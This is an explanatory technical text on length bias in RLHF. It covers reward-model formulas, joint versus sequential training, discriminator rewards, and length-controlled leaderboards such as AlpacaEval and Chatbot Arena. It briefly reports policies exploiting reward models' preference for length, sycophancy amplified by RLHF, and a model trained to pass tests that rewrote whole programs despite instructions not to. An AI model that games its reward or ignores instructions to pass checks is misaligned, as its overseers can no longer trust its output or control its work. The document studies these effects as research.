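Even a reward model that matches raters' choices exactly can produce a policy that goes much further, as in the example of the wedding summaries. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general formula for how optimisation changes a model's behaviour. They apply it to flattery and agreement, but it holds for any bounded quantity, including the length of an answer under a token limit. With β again setting the size of the KL penalty,

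change in average length = Cov(length, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

where the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's answers to one prompt. Length grows if longer answers tend to have larger values of exp(r/β).

Suppose the reference policy writes 100 tokens half the time and 200 tokens the other half. Raters prefer the longer answer 51.25% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.05. With β at 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, the optimal policy writes the longer answer 78% of the time, and the average rises from 150 tokens to 178. If raters prefer the longer answer 55.7% of the time, as in WebGPT, the optimal policy writes it 99.7% of the time. In both cases the reward model matches the raters' preference accurately, and the exaggeration comes from maximising a score fitted to a mixed set of choices.

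When the rewards vary little compared with β, the formula is approximately

change in average length ≈ ρ · sd(length) · sd(r) / β,

where ρ is the correlation between length and reward, and sd is the standard deviation. A correlation of 0.72 therefore doesn't determine how far a policy will drift, since the spread of the scores matters too. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out, two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies. A test of accuracy on held-out comparisons would not detect the difference.

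Some developers skip further training and use the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several generated answers. Only the ranking matters here, so even a tiny reward for length selects the longest answer if the scores would otherwise be equal.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, trained a reward model on about 700,000 pairs of answers, and the chosen answer was the longer one in roughly 60% of them. When the model picked the best of eight answers, its picks averaged 3,072 characters. The picks of a second reward model, also trained on mismatched prompts and answers, averaged 1,770 characters. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the second model's picks to a fixed set of rival answers 53% of the time and the first model's 50% of the time, so the extra length brought no advantage.

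### Chosen and rejected answers in larger datasets

Zhang and colleagues also compared the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers in four collections:

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen (words) | Rejected (words) | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LMSYS-Arena | Users of a public chatbot comparison site | 192 | 160 | 20% |
| RLHFlow | Mixed sources | 167 | 140 | 19% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 | 239 | 36% |
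| UltraFeedback | GPT-4, after rating four qualities | 198 | 175 | 13% |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4 generally favors longer answers more than people do. The figures in the table can't establish this alone, because each dataset has different prompts and answers. AlpacaEval, for instance, compares 258 models with GPT-4, and weak models may write short answers that would lose for other reasons. The two GPT-4 datasets also differ from each other. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gave separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and the researchers suggest that this made length and format affect its scores less.

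Chosen and rejected answers sometimes barely differ in length. In the human comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940.

For *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its choices were 7.5% longer than the answers it rejected, and it picked the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts, against 20% by chance. The correlation between length and reward across all the answers was 0.31. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 for another reward model. Both correlations are well below the figures from 2023, but neither was measured across eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't show how much reward models have improved.

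### Where people and reward models disagree

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from content by editing answers. They took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, the comparison site behind the LMSYS-Arena data, and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to be longer while changing "nothing else", and rewrote the longer version to be shorter. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because GPT-4o edited both rewrites.

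Four reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. The models were all trained on the same comparisons, the Skywork collection, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. But on these pairs they favored the opposite length from people, which the loss of other information can't easily explain. A model that had only missed the raters' other reasons should have shown almost no length preference, or the same one people had.

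The training data doesn't obviously explain the disagreement either. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs and found that length was related to human choice in much the same way as in the edited pairs. Across the five features they studied (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation with the choice was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

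The human result is less firm than the percentages suggest. Three paid participants judged each pair, and 89 of the 100 pairs had a majority. The published agreement rate of 71.9% implies that participants were unanimous on only about one in six of those 89. A majority for the shorter answer was therefore usually two votes to one, and individual participants probably chose the longer answer about 40% of the time.

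The edits also changed content and wording. In the paper's example, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that adds a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, mentions the stress hormone cortisol, and replaces "strengthens muscles" with "muscular fortification". Some participants may have disliked the stiff wording more than the extra length.

Chatbot Arena's own users chose answers that were 20% longer than the ones they rejected. Different models had written the answers in each pair, so the extra words could add information. When an editor lengthened a single answer, most people preferred the shorter version. The simplest reading is that people want what longer answers often contain and have little preference for length itself, although the two groups of judges were different.

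Reward models can give a sentence a higher score when it contains extra text. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested four of them on sentences with and without a clause beginning "rather than", and all four scored the longer version higher. A different clause of the same length produced most of the same gain, and longer clauses produced larger gains. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several newer reward models penalise verbosity, while an older one rewards it.

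When language models supply the comparisons, the preference for padding may already be in the data. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave model judges pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, and separate pairs in which one answer was incomplete. Three judges favoured padding, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where zero means indifference, while Claude scored −0.12. All four usually identified the complete answer, so the three that favoured padding could also detect when length was useful. A reward model trained on those three judges' choices would learn to favour padding even if it fitted the data perfectly.

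## What happens when one reward model is trained on both kinds of data?

If people write short answers and raters choose longer ones, the two kinds of data push a shared reward model in opposite directions on length. The outcome depends on how much weight the demonstrations carry and how long the reference policy's answers are. A jointly trained reward model can penalise length even when raters chose the longer answer 60% of the time. These conclusions follow from the training objective. No published experiment seems to have isolated the conflict, though in several, rewards learned from demonstrations made answers far too long or caused their length to fluctuate.

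### Two gradients on one reward

In the usual sequential pipeline, demonstrations and comparisons meet only in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues fit one reward to both in a method they call Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). For any reward r, let π_r be the policy that is optimal under r and the usual KL penalty. AIHF looks for the r that maximises

w · E_demonstrations[log π_r(y | x)] + E_comparisons[log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)],

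where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers and w is the weight on the demonstrations. The demonstration term is high when a policy trained on r would be likely to write what the demonstration writers wrote. The comparison term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

Training follows the gradient of this objective, written ∇, which gives the direction in which to change the reward model's parameters. The formula given earlier for the optimal policy is, in logarithms,

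log π_r(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising the reward of any answer also raises Z(x), in proportion to how often the policy gives that answer. The two terms therefore have these gradients:

demonstrations: (1/β) · (E_demonstrations[∇r] − E_policy[∇r])

comparisons: E_comparisons[(1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) · (∇r⁺ − ∇r⁻)]

The demonstration gradient raises the reward of written answers and lowers the reward of the policy's own answers. The comparison gradient raises the reward of chosen answers and lowers the reward of rejected ones. The published version of the demonstration gradient omits 1/β, which amounts to rescaling w. Li and colleagues alternate between improving the policy under the current reward and updating the reward with a demonstration, a new answer from the policy and a comparison.

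To see what this does to length, suppose the reward is a content score plus θ times the answer's length. The gradient for θ is then

(w/β) · (average demonstration length − average policy length) + average of (1 − σ(r⁺ − r⁻)) · (chosen length − rejected length).

The Reddit summaries from earlier illustrate both parts. The man with the beach date wrote 21 words and the trained policy wrote 28, so with w and β set to 1, that demonstration contributes 21 − 28 = −7. In the wedding vote, the summary with 12 extra words won four to three. If the two summaries have equal scores at the start, each vote for the longer one contributes +6 and each vote for the shorter one contributes −6, for an average of about +0.9 per vote. Split votes mostly cancel, but every demonstration shorter than the policy's answer pushes θ down.

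A comparison affects θ less once the reward model confidently predicts the rater's choice, but the demonstrations keep affecting θ as long as the policy's average length differs from the writers', whatever the raters prefer.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one short and one long. Writers give the long answer 20% of the time, raters prefer it to the short one 60% of the time, and β is 1. The example follows a two-answer case that Li and colleagues use to compare sequential and joint training, with numbers chosen to represent a length gap.

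Under sequential training, the SFT model learns to give the long answer 20% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4. The reward model scores the long answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds by e^0.41, or 1.5, which raises them to 0.375, so the policy gives the long answer 27% of the time. Li and colleagues show that this is the same as adding two rewards. The demonstrations imply a reward difference of log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for the long answer, the comparisons imply +0.41, and the sum, −0.98, is the log of the policy's final odds.

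Joint training averages instead. Let p be the policy's probability of giving the long answer, and start from a reference policy that finds both answers equally likely. With equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, the gradients balance when

(0.2 − p) + (0.6 − p) = 0,

so p is 40%. The same reward has to explain the raters' choices, and it now scores the short answer 0.41 higher. It predicts that raters will choose the long answer 40% of the time, although they chose it 60% of the time.

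The reference policy makes a large difference. If joint training starts from the SFT model, which already gives the long answer 20% of the time, the demonstrations have nothing to correct at first. The comparisons can raise the reward for the long answer until the policy drifts noticeably past the writers:

| Training | Reference policy | Reward lead of the long answer | Policy gives the long answer |
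|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sequential | SFT model | +0.41 | 27% |
| Joint | Both answers equally likely | −0.41 | 40% |
| Joint | SFT model | +0.24 | 24% |

The sign of the reward does not reliably predict how much the policy writes. The jointly trained policy with a penalty on the long answer gives that answer more often than the one with a bonus, because the two policies were different to begin with.

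A smaller β makes the gap between the methods much larger. At 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, the sequential policy would give the long answer 99.9% of the time. With w still at 1, the joint policy would give it just over 20% of the time from either starting point. When the KL penalty is weak, even a small reward advantage for the long answer moves the policy far from the writers' behavior, so the demonstration gradient keeps that advantage close to zero. At the exact optimum, joint training therefore prevents the amplification described earlier, but it does so by largely overriding the raters' preferences.

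### Does averaging correct an error or create a compromise?

Li and colleagues expect joint training to do better than sequential training mainly because it averages the two kinds of data. Suppose two answers are equally good, and a developer has 100 demonstrations, split 50–50 between them, and ten comparisons, which happen to split 6–4. Sequential training gives the favoured answer 60% of the time, because it treats the ten noisy comparisons as if they were as reliable as the demonstrations. Joint training pools the counts and gives that answer 56/110, or 51%, of the time. If demonstrations and comparisons both reflect one true probability p, the variance of the joint estimate is p(1 − p) divided by the total number of examples, which is lower than for either kind of data alone.

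This argument assumes that writers and raters differ only by chance. If they differ because writing and judging are different tasks, collecting more data will make the 20% and 60% figures more precise but will not close the gap between them. The joint policy then settles at an average weighted by how much of each kind of data the developer collected. From an even starting point, the reward favours the long answer only if there are more than three comparisons for every demonstration. With 36 comparisons per demonstration, the number of pairs in one ranking of nine outputs, the policy would give the long answer 59% of the time. Sequential training gives 27% whatever the ratio.

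A developer could fault sequential training for not accounting for how much evidence there is on each side, and joint training for using the size of the datasets to determine what people want.

Some of Li and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated robots, where it is safe to assume that demonstrations should get the higher reward. In a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, the demonstrations scored about 3,560 on the true reward, the preferred movements in the comparisons about 3,025 and the rejected ones about 2,345. The demonstrations were better than both, so raising their reward was correct. With text, demonstrations can rank below a model's output, as when OpenAI's labelers preferred a trained model's summaries to the human-written ones.

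### A reward that depends only on length

To see how far answers grow or shrink, which the two-answer example can't show, let the reward be θ times length, where length is measured in hundreds of tokens. Suppose the reference policy's lengths follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and let β be 1. A normal distribution allows a few impossible negative lengths, but it keeps the algebra simple. Multiplying this distribution by e^(θ · length) moves its mean to 2 + θ and leaves its spread unchanged, so each increase of 0.1 in θ adds ten tokens to the average answer.

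The demonstrations average 1.5, or 150 tokens. Their gradient is 1.5 − (2 + θ) = −0.5 − θ. Raters compare answers that are 100 tokens apart and choose the longer one 60% of the time, which gives a gradient of 0.6 − σ(θ). Training stops where

w(−0.5 − θ) + 0.6 − σ(θ) = 0.

Solving this for different weights gives:

| Training | Reference average (tokens) | θ | Policy average (tokens) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
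| Comparisons only | 200 | +0.41 | 241 |
| Joint, w = 0.1 | 200 | +0.14 | 214 |
| Joint, w = 0.2 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Joint, w = 1 | 200 | −0.32 | 168 |
| Demonstrations only | 200 | −0.50 | 150 |
| Joint, w = 1 | 150 | +0.08 | 158 |
| Sequential | 150 | +0.41 | 191 |

On the same data, the reward model can favor either long or short answers, depending on the weight w. The sign changes at w = 0.2 because, when θ is zero, the demonstrations push it down with a force of 0.5w and the comparisons push it up with a force of 0.1, so the two cancel at that weight. Length then has no effect on the reward, even though both the writers and the raters had length preferences.

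A reward model with a negative θ would also predict the raters' own choices poorly. Because length is its only input, it would always score the shorter answer higher and be right in 40% of pairs, compared with 60% for a model with any positive θ. In a real reward model, which also learns about content, the same problem would modestly lower accuracy on pairs where raters chose the longer answer.

If the reference policy already averages 150 tokens, the demonstrations no longer favor shorter answers, and θ at w = 1 rises from −0.32 to +0.08. This situation can arise when a developer first fine-tunes on the demonstrations and uses the result as the reference. Much of the apparent conflict thus comes from the difference in length between the writers' answers and those of the model that training starts from. The demonstrations still limit growth in length, since the policy averages 158 tokens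 under joint training and 191 under sequential training. But the Phi-3-mini experiment showed that an SFT model does not always match the lengths of its demonstrations, and the conflict would return if the reference's answers were longer than the demonstrations.

By the same equation, removing length bias from the comparisons alone leaves a length penalty in the reward. Length balancing, for example, lowers the share of comparisons won by the longer answer from 0.6 to 0.5. With w at 0.1 and a reference averaging 200 tokens, θ is then −0.14 and the policy averages 186 tokens. The penalty comes from the demonstrations, which are now the only data with a length bias. For the reward to be neutral on length at this weight, raters would have to choose the longer answer 55% of the time.

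### Recognising the writer by length

A large reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it may fit both kinds of data without resolving the conflict between them. Most comparisons are between two model outputs, while demonstrations often come from people. The reward model could fit both by scoring anything that looks human-written highly and, among answers that look model-written, scoring longer ones higher. The reward would then partly measure whether a person or a model wrote the answer, and length is an easy clue to that.

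For rewards learned by ranking demonstrations above a model's own answers, this is a theorem. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, consider a small "student" model that learns from a stronger "teacher" model's answers. A *discriminator*, which is a reward model trained to tell the two sources apart, scores each answer, and the student learns to raise its score. With a Bradley–Terry loss and no limit on the discriminator's flexibility, the best possible score is

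r(x, y) = log(probability that the teacher writes y / probability that the student writes y) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. An answer scores well if the teacher is more likely than the student to write it. If the teacher is better in every respect, this is a reasonable stand-in for quality. If the teacher is merely briefer, the score will reward brevity.

The score also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose the writers give the long answer 20% of the time, as before, and the policy gives it 50% of the time. The long answer then scores log(0.2/0.5) − log(0.8/0.5) = −1.39 relative to the short one. If the policy overshoots and gives the long answer only 10% of the time, the difference becomes +0.81. The reward for length has reversed, even though the quality of the answers and the writers' habits haven't changed.

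A reward that keeps reversing could make length oscillate, and one experiment with human-written text shows something like this. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a discriminator to tell Reddit users' stories from a model's. When the discriminator read the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. The researchers then had another model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only these summaries. Training became steadier, and the stories did better with a model judge.

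Ma and colleagues steady the reward differently, by filling half of each discriminator batch with answers from earlier versions of the student. In their own example, this reduces an advantage of 2.77 for one kind of answer to 2.01, so the reward reacts less to the student's latest change. Across two students, three judges and four benchmarks, the method improved results by one to two percentage points on average. But old answers also make the reward lag behind the current policy. In the example above, if half the policy's answers came from when it wrote 50% long and half from when it wrote 10% long, the reward would still be 0.54 higher for the short answer, although the current policy was already writing too few long ones. Ma and colleagues make explicit in their analysis that the method helps only if the gain in stability outweighs this kind of error.

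### What happens if the reward stops changing

Developers normally learn the reward once and freeze it instead, which can go wrong more dramatically. Suppose the policy averages 150 tokens and the demonstrations 200, both with a standard deviation of 100. The log ratio of the two distributions then rises by 0.5 for every 100 tokens at all lengths, including those beyond 200. With β at 1, the KL penalty keeps the policy's average at exactly 200 tokens, but with β at 0.05, the policy would average 1,150.

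Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) report a similar runaway in answer length in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a student on answers from GPT-5-Chat, trained a discriminator on the student's outputs for two epochs, and then froze it. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. For their main results, Chi and colleagues chose checkpoints partly for acceptable answer length, so those results are weak evidence of how well the method controls length by itself.

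The frozen reward of Wiliński and colleagues, which made answers far longer than the demonstrations, shows the mechanism most clearly. In a separate test, they fitted a discriminator using only length and five topic features. On held-out answers, its scores correlated with length at 0.94 for demonstrations aimed at adults and 0.92 for those aimed at children. Some dependence on length is expected with so few features, but these scores reflected little besides length.

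Their full reward also used ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. As the frozen version of this reward drove length up, the policy's answers came to outscore the demonstrations they imitated about 92% of the time. Judged quality also suffered. The resulting policy beat the original model in 58.1% of decided comparisons, while a policy trained with a regularly refitted reward won 85.8%. Length was the frozen reward's main weakness, since the frozen and refitted rewards did about equally well (83.7% and 84.6%) when length was left out of the features.

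Another of their tests shows how much a discriminator can depend on which model wrote an answer. It scored GPT-5.1's demonstrations above GPT-OSS-20B's answers 87.5% of the time. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the special instructions for demonstrations and one without, the figure fell to 67.6%. Much of the original separation apparently came from the difference between the two models rather than from the instructions. When the discriminator was used to pick the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, its picks beat a random alternative only 58.2% of the time. This may be partly because, as the researchers suggest, the 16 answers were too similar for selection to help much.

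### Demonstrations as automatic winners

Several methods turn demonstrations into comparisons by treating the written answer as the preferred one. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same demonstration gradient as AIHF. In practice, it pairs each demonstration with an answer from the current policy, labels the demonstration as preferred, and fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the pairs. If demonstrations are usually shorter than the policy's answers, the preferred answer will usually be the shorter one, regardless of which a rater would have chosen, because no rater is involved.

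Rewards learned from demonstrations can still predict what people prefer. On Reddit summaries, Zeng and colleagues' reward model predicted human comparisons more accurately over successive rounds, even though it had not been trained on any. The policy's win rate against the model that supplied the demonstrations rose from 24% to 33%. But the model that supplied the demonstrations had been trained by reinforcement learning on human comparisons, so its summaries already reflected the raters' preferences, quite possibly including their preference for length. Demonstrations written by people would not have given the reward model this advantage.

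On a general test of reward models, the same approach raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 69.8%, with most of the improvement in chat. Accuracy on safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about the same as guessing. Training a reward model to favour the style of good chat answers evidently does not ensure that it scores safe answers higher than unsafe ones.

*Self-play fine-tuning* (SPIN) does not use a separate reward model. Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), and *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for training language models, describes the steps. The developer keeps a copy of the model as the reference and has it answer every prompt in the demonstration data. The developer then pairs each generated answer with the demonstration for the same prompt, marking the demonstration as chosen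 and the generated answer as rejected. The model trains on these pairs by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which fits a policy directly to comparisons and treats β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) as the reward. The updated model becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

Chen and colleagues report that answers typically became more concise in later rounds and closer to the written demonstrations. One example is a question about how economic growth in Horsham compares with that of nearby towns. The demonstration is a two-sentence reply explaining that no current data are available and suggesting where to look. They give examples rather than measurements of length, but the demonstration gradient should shorten answers when the model starts out wordier than its demonstrations.

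SPIN's built-in reward can be a poor measure of quality. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on chat answers, it picked the better of two answers 31% of the time after one round and 22% after two, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Their separately trained reward model reached 80% after its second round. We can't tell from these scores whether length was responsible.

Li and colleagues also tried a version of AIHF that adds raters' comparisons to SPIN's pairs in a single loss, where the two can conflict directly over length. Suppose the model writes 100 words where a person wrote 40, and a rater chooses a 120-word answer over a 90-word one. Both pairs get the same kind of label, but the first favors the person's shorter answer and lowers the reward for length, while the second raises it.

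### Why existing experiments do not show the conflict

In the theory behind AIHF, Li and colleagues assume "for ease of exposition" that the two answers in each comparison have the same length. This simplifies the notation, and their method doesn't depend on it. But if the answers are equally long, the comparison gradient for θ is zero, so a conflict over length can't arise in the analysis.

For the smaller models, the choice of data again hides any systematic gap between demonstrations and preferred answers. The demonstrations were 10,000 answers that raters had chosen in Anthropic's comparisons, so the gap should be small. Joint training did clearly better than sequential training on this data, which supports joint training when the two kinds of data agree. Scored by a separate reward model, the jointly trained policy averaged 1.17 with 5,000 comparisons and 1.19 with 10,000, while the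 sequentially trained policy averaged 0.71 and 0.90.

For a larger model with 7 billion parameters, they combined about 208,000 model-written conversations with 61,100 comparisons and limited each training sequence to 512 tokens. Joint training averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks, against 63.2% for DPO. These benchmarks test knowledge, common sense and mathematics, mostly through multiple-choice questions, so a change in answer length would barely affect the scores. The jointly trained reward model was also slightly more accurate than one trained on comparisons alone (72.6% against 71.2%). The gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on chat questions fell by about one point, which might be due to a conflict over length or to chance.

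Li and colleagues varied the weight on demonstrations in a simpler version of the method, which adds an SFT term to DPO. Average benchmark scores were 63.5% with a weight of 0.01, 63.8% with 0.001 and 64.3% with 0.0001. These weights aren't comparable with those in the length example, because the SFT term sums log probabilities over every token of an answer and is far larger before weighting. Still, the scores suggest that a small weight is enough, at least for questions with short answers.

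To test the conflict directly, an experiment would need human demonstrations and human comparisons for the same prompts, and would have to vary only w while recording answer length. The closest is by Damani and colleagues, who used 25,000 human-written stories as demonstrations. During training, a model judge compared each new story with a human one, and the reward was the judge's verdict multiplied by the discriminator's estimated probability that a person had written the new story. The reward therefore favoured stories that matched the judge's preferences, while the discriminator limited how far they moved from human writing.

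With both signals, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Sequential training (SFT, then reinforcement learning on the judge's verdicts) produced stories that won slightly more often but were much less like human writing. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. Raising the KL penalty helped only a little. Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty applies token by token, while style is a property of the whole text, and the same could be said of length. However, they multiplied two separate rewards, whereas AIHF fits one, and their judge was a model. They attribute the swings in length to the discriminator's reliance on length, not to a disagreement between the discriminator and the judge.

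The bug-fixing experiment shows that the two signals need not conflict. Human programmers usually fix a bug with a small edit. A model trained only to pass the tests rewrote whole programs, despite instructions not to. Adding the discriminator raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as people's. A small edit can pass every test, and a larger one earns no extra credit, whereas raters comparing two answers to a question often prefer the one with more in it.

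## How much of a rater's preference survives when length is held equal?

A *length-controlled comparison* estimates how often one system would win if both wrote equally long answers. Suppose a model wins 70% of comparisons with answers twice as long as its rival's, and each one-unit increase in the natural log of the length ratio adds 0.8 to its log odds of winning. A 70% win rate is 0.85 in log odds. Doubling the length contributes 0.8 × ln 2, or 0.55, and subtracting that leaves 0.29, which is a win rate of about 57%.

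To estimate the 0.8, analysts need pairs in which the length ratio varies. As with the wedding summaries, votes at a single ratio would fit any division of the 0.85 between length and everything else. If the model won 57% of the time at equal length, 70% at twice the length and 80% at four times the length, then each doubling would add about 0.55 to the log-odds, and the coefficient would be 0.8.

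Stiennon and colleagues applied this method to Reddit summaries in 2020. Since 2024, two public leaderboards, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, have used versions of it to rank chatbots. A model judges the answers on AlpacaEval, and people judge them on Chatbot Arena.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval scores a model by how often it beats a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and it gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The benchmark's makers did not correct for length at first, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they examined. Once developers began competing on the leaderboard, they could gain far more from long answers than they probably could have with human voters.

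Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and instruction x,

P(m beats b) = σ((θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x).

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- **Length:** d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight on length. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96, and no difference counts as more than 1.
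- **Instruction:** γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how strongly that difficulty affects the result for this model. This term makes the other estimates more precise.

The researchers estimate γ_x once from all the models together, then fit the remaining terms, including φ, separately for each model, so adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the 805 instructions. The result still behaves like a win rate, since the baseline scores 50% against itself and swapping the two systems turns 60% into 40%.

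To see how easily a developer could manipulate the score, Dubois and colleagues asked several models either to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information or to "answer with as much detail as possible". The table gives win rates against the baseline's standard answers:

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
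|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |

Across all the models they tested, the spread between the three prompts, measured as a normalised standard deviation, fell from 25% to 10%.

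The GPT-4 Turbo row is the most informative because it compares the model with its own standard answers. In log odds, length control removes about nine-tenths of the advantage from asking for detail and about three-quarters of the disadvantage from asking for concision. The rest of that disadvantage may remain because the concise answers lost content that the judge valued, or because the correction is too small. The regression estimates φ from how length varies between instructions, and a prompt that shortens every answer at once may have a different effect.

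Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of human voters on Chatbot Arena. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation, a measure of how well two rankings agree, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for an improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking did not control for length at the time, so any preference voters had for long answers could affect it. If they had rewarded length as heavily as GPT-4 Turbo did, removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval should have made the two rankings agree less.

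Some models' rankings changed a lot when length was held equal. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of the open model Mistral, tuned on preferences and using the best of 16 answers, wrote 28% more than the baseline and fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. The largest falls were among open models that had gone through preference training, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's tendency to favor longer answers.

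### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control*, which adds four features of the answers to the regression:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

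The features are differences in token length and in the number of Markdown lists, headers and bold passages (Markdown is the markup that chatbots use for formatting). Each difference is divided by the sum for the two answers and then normalised. For length, the starting point is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The Arena uses the same length coefficient for every model, unlike AlpacaEval.

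| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Assuming the features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's wins about 56% of the time. At equal length, an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the regression leaves length out, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. A feature's coefficient can likewise include the effect of a related feature that the analyst did not measure.

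The corrections changed the overall ranking, in which models with similar scores can share a place:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, both small, cheap models, had tied with much larger ones. On a subset of hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

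A second leaderboard with human voters shows similar effects on newer models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application in which users occasionally choose between two answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. These raw rates include any difference in quality between models that write short answers and models that write long ones. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th, while GPT-5 Chat rose from 2nd to 1st.

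Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores, lists style control as the default view of the text ranking of October 28, 2026. LMArena (2025) found the style-control coefficients fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

But they do not carry over to every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking went back to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 the site used the same technique to adjust for two other biases in comparisons that interrupt an ordinary chat: users favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

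### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a second-place ranking on the Arena, but the ranking belonged to a special version that Meta had not released. Meta's launch announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" without explaining how it differed from the released model. The Arena's operators called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and wrote that Meta should have made this clearer (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

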